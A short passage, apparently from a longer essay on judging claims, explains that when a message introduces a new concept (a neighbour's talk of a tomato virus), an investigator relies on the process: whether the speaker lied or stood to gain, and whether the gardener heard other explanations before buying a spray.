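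When a message introduces a new concept, as the neighbour did with the tomato virus, the range of ideals is usually too wide to help, and a declared model may not yet include the hypothesis. The investigator then has to rely mostly on the process. He can ask whether the speaker lied or had something to gain, and whether the gardener had a chance to hear about other causes of yellow leaves before she paid for the spray.
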